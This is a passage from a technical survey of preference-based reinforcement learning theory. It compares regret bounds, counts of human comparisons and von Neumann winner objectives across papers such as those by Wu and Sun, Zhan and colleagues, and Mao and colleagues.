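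In *Human-in-the-loop*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) use the actual probability that a trajectory from one policy beats a trajectory from another. They assume that some policy wins at least half the time against every other policy, and they measure regret by how far that policy's win rate against the learner's policies exceeds 1/2. Wang and colleagues observe that such a policy always exists because it may randomise. They identify it as the von Neumann winner, the mixture that no opponent beats on average. In the cycle above, this mixture runs A, B and C with probabilities of about 41%, 29% and 29% and earns a mean reward of 2, whereas always running B would earn 2.2. A learner can therefore have no regret by this definition and still earn less than the best mean reward.

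Chen and colleagues allow preferences and transitions to come from any known classes of functions with a low eluder dimension. Roughly, the eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which the function's value at each input is still uncertain after the learner has seen its values at the earlier ones. For preferences that are linear in d features, it is about d, up to a logarithmic factor.

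These algorithms can require a search over an enormous set of policies. Wu and Sun (2024), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, gave the first algorithm with both sublinear worst-case regret and polynomial running time. They assume that transitions and the reward of each step are linear in d known features of the state and action. In each round, the learner:

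1. fits the reward weights to past comparisons and adds random noise to them;
2. estimates future rewards backwards from the last step, again adding noise;
3. runs the policy that looks best under these noisy estimates, along with the policy from the previous round;
4. asks for a comparison only if it is sufficiently unsure which trajectory the person would prefer.

The noise makes the learner explore. The noisy reward is still a sum over steps, so dynamic programming can find the policy that maximizes it without checking every policy.

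| | Preference model | Transitions | Regret bound, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | logistic, d trajectory features | known | SHd√T |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | logistic, d trajectory features | unknown | (√d + H² + S)√(dT) + √(SATH) |
| Chen and colleagues | low eluder dimension | unknown | polynomial in d and H, times √T |
| Wu and Sun | reward linear in d step features | unknown | d³H^(5/2)γ√T + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³ |

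In the last row, γ = √(κ + B²), where B limits the size of the reward weights and κ measures how flat the link between rewards and win rates can be. Under the logistic model with rewards of up to 1 per step, κ = 2 + e^H + e^(−H), which is about 150 for a horizon of 5 and 485 million for a horizon of 20. κ grows with the horizon because longer trajectories can differ more in total reward. When one trajectory is far better than another, it wins almost every time, so the outcome provides little information about how much better it is. If each trajectory's total reward is between 0 and 1, κ is about 5 for any horizon.

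Wu and Sun's bound also covers tabular problems, with one feature for each state-action pair. With 50 states and 10 actions, d is 500 and the last term contains a factor of about 10²³. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but its guarantee is too weak to be useful at any realistic number of rounds.

### Why √T is possible here

These √T bounds for trajectory comparisons assume that preferences stay fixed and follow a model with limited complexity, whereas the T^(2/3) rate for state-wise comparisons allows arbitrary preferences that change between episodes. Because the assumptions differ, the bounds don't show that trajectory comparisons are easier to learn from.

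If preferences are fixed, the learner can pool all its comparisons. If it has one unknown weight to estimate, its error after n informative comparisons is about 1/√n. If the regret in the next round is proportional to that error, total regret over T rounds is about 2√T times the constant of proportionality.

The model also lets the learner get useful information without running a bad policy. Comparing two nearly optimal policies with different features helps estimate the weights of the features that differ. Policies with the same features have the same score, so the learner doesn't need to tell them apart. Borda scores with arbitrary preferences lack this property, as in the two-group problem of Saha and colleagues.

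Dueling bandits with fixed linear utilities also allow √T regret, so the difference in rates comes mainly from what the learner can assume about preferences, not from whether people compare trajectories or arms.

### How many comparisons are enough?

Human judgments usually cost more than running a policy, so several papers count comparisons separately from steps in the environment. Xu and colleagues look for a policy whose mean reward is within ε of the best, with total rewards scaled between 0 and 1. To rule out preference cycles, they assume the better of two policies wins with probability at least 1/2 plus a constant times the difference in their mean rewards.

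One learner works backwards from the last step, treating the actions at each state as arms in a dueling bandit. To compare two actions, it takes each one, follows the policy it has already learned for later steps, and gets a preference between the two resulting partial trajectories. With a simulator that can start from any state and a consistency condition on preferences, this takes about H²SA/ε² comparisons, up to a logarithmic factor. Any method needs at least order SA/ε² comparisons. For S = 50 states, A = 10 actions, H = 5 steps and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 1.25 million and 50,000.

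Without a simulator, the learner has to reach a state before studying it. Xu and colleagues assign an artificial reward of 1 for arriving at that state and use a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to learn how to get there.

Known features can reduce the number of comparisons much further. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate exploration from human feedback. Their learner estimates the transitions, chooses pairs of policies whose features differ in directions it hasn't yet covered, and records their trajectories. Only then does it ask people to compare them. Leaving out the horizon and bounds on features and weights, the costs are

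- trajectory pairs: (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε²,
- human comparisons: κ²d²/ε².

The algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues reportedly needs the larger number of both. With 50 states, 10 actions, 10 features and κ = 5.1, separating the two tasks reduces the comparisons from about 250,000/ε² to 2,600/ε². The smaller number doesn't depend directly on the number of states or actions, but this helps only if a few features can describe the rewards. If every state-action pair needs its own feature, d = SA and the number of comparisons again grows with the number of states and actions.

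Wang and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons in a different way. Their method supplies an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with a reward for each trajectory. It keeps a set of reward functions consistent with people's past answers. If these functions give a trajectory nearly the same reward, the method returns their estimate without asking anyone. Otherwise, it asks people for repeated comparisons between that trajectory and a fixed reference trajectory. The number of comparisons depends on how complex the reward is and how accurate the supplied rewards must be, but not directly on how many episodes the algorithm runs.

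In Wu and Sun's algorithm, the threshold for asking a person to compare two trajectories controls a trade-off between regret and the number of comparisons. Ignoring factors other than the number of rounds T, the regret bound is of order T^(1−β) and the bound on comparisons is of order T^(2β), for any β up to 1/2. With a million rounds, β = 1/2 gives 1,000 for the regret and a million for the comparisons, while β = 1/4 gives about 32,000 for the regret and 1,000 for the comparisons.

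### Work from 2025 and 2026

A comparison between two trajectories doesn't show how good each one was or which steps made it good. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies the second problem by letting the learner see a numerical reward, but only for the whole episode. Its algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best using about CdH³/ε² episodes, where d measures the complexity of the reward and value functions. C, the coverability, is small if one fixed distribution at each step can cover the states and actions that any policy visits. In a tabular problem, C is at most SA.

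They extend the algorithm to trajectory comparisons under the logistic model and prove that it can use data equally efficiently. Their algorithm estimates rewards and future values together. They show that fitting the rewards first and then planning with them can trap the learner in a region where it never collects the data needed to correct its mistake.

The same paper proves that a learner can need far more episodes when the rewards of individual steps are withheld. It constructs a problem with two steps and known transitions where the reward is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of d features. If the learner sees the reward of each step, about d²/ε² episodes are enough. If it sees only the total, it needs a number that grows exponentially with d. Efficient learning from totals therefore depends on how hard it is to infer the reward of a whole trajectory, which can be hard even when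 the reward at every step is simple.

Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, replace a fixed list of features with a kernel, which measures how similar two states and actions are. This allows infinitely many features, with a parameter β > 1 that is larger for smoother functions. The regret grows as T raised to the power

1 − (β − 1)² / (2β(β + 1)).

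For β = 2, 5 and 10, the exponents are about 0.92, 0.73 and 0.63. They approach 1/2 only for very smooth functions and exceed 2/3 when β is below about 7.6. So even with fixed preferences and a hidden reward, the regret bound can grow faster than T^(2/3) if the reward and transitions are too complex.

Mao, Fan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, prove a √T bound that covers a broad range of models. They introduce the Dual Episodic Eluder Dimension, which adapts the eluder dimension to feedback that arrives once per episode and only as a comparison. When rewards and transitions are linear in d features, this dimension is of order dH, and the regret is of order

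dH√T × max(H^(3/2), 1/c),

up to logarithms, where c is a problem-dependent constant. The factor of d compares with d³ in the leading term of Wu and Sun's bound, a difference of 250,000 for a problem with 500 features.

Mao and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences isn't fundamentally less efficient than learning from numerical rewards. This applies when the new dimension is small. It doesn't contradict the exponential lower bound for outcome rewards, and it doesn't extend to arbitrary preferences that change between episodes.

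### Comparing policies without a hidden reward

If people's preferences between trajectories are cyclic, no hidden reward can represent them. In that case, Wang and colleagues look for the von Neumann winner among policies. They imagine two players, each controlling a separate copy of the environment and trying to produce the trajectory that wins the comparison. If neither player can do better by changing policy, both policies are von Neumann winners.

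The von Neumann winner can also differ from the policy with the highest mean reward when a reward exists. If the only options are the safe and risky policies from the logistic example, the von Neumann winner is the safe one, which wins 55% of comparisons.

The game is much easier to solve when preferences depend only on the final states. Wang and colleagues run two copies of a learning algorithm designed for rewards that change between episodes. After each episode, a person compares the two final states. The copy whose state wins receives a reward of 1, the other receives 0, and all earlier steps have a reward of zero. Each copy's rewards change as the other learns, so the algorithm needs a guarantee that holds against an adversary that reacts to past episodes.

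If an algorithm's regret over T rounds is at most bT^(1−c) with high probability, then (4b/ε)^(1/c) rounds are enough to find an ε-approximate von Neumann winner. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues has regret of order HS√(AT), so it needs about 16H²S²A/ε² rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. With S = 50 states, A = 10 actions, H = 5 steps and ε = 0.1, this is about a billion rounds.

The dependence on ε is the same as for algorithms with √T regret, even though preferences between final states can be arbitrary. This is possible because the objective is different, and each outcome is a direct, noisy observation of the reward the players compete for. Neither player has to compare its policy with uniformly random opponents, as it would to estimate a Borda score.

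This reduction no longer works when preferences depend on whole trajectories, because the reward doesn't belong to a single state. Wang and colleagues instead adapt an algorithm that keeps a set of plausible models and plans optimistically, under further conditions on the models' complexity.

Colaço Carr and colleagues avoid the difficulty by comparing single moments instead of trajectories. Their objective draws one state and action from each policy's long-run behaviour and asks which the person prefers. If x and x′ are the two policies' long-run occupancy measures, and M is the probability of winning minus 1/2, the first policy's average margin is

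Σ x(s, a) x′(s′, a′) M((s, a), (s′, a′)), summed over both states and both actions.

This objective is linear in each occupancy measure, so using history doesn't improve a policy. The result assumes that every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single group of recurring states. A linear program then finds an optimal policy using SA + S + 1 variables. With 50 states and 10 actions, that is 551 variables, whereas the standard method would need one for each of the 10⁵⁰ deterministic policies. However, preferences can't depend on combinations of moments. In the news example, all three policies have the same occupancy measure, so this objective can't distinguish variety from repetition.

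For larger problems, they propose an iterative algorithm. It uses each action's average margin against the current policy as a reward, computes the long-term effect of each action and updates the action probabilities with exponential weights. After n iterations, any opponent's advantage over the final policy is at most on the order of 1/√n. This guarantee covers computation in a known environment, so it is not a regret bound for a learner that must discover the transitions.

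They also tested neural-network versions on 13 simulated control tasks, most with episodes of up to 2,048 steps, against an earlier method that compares trajectories. In 12 of the 13 tasks, the new method's 95% confidence interval for learning speed was above or overlapped the earlier method's, though overlapping intervals don't establish an advantage on a particular task. The preferences in 11 of the tasks came from an ordinary numerical reward, so only two tested the cyclic preferences that the method was designed to handle.
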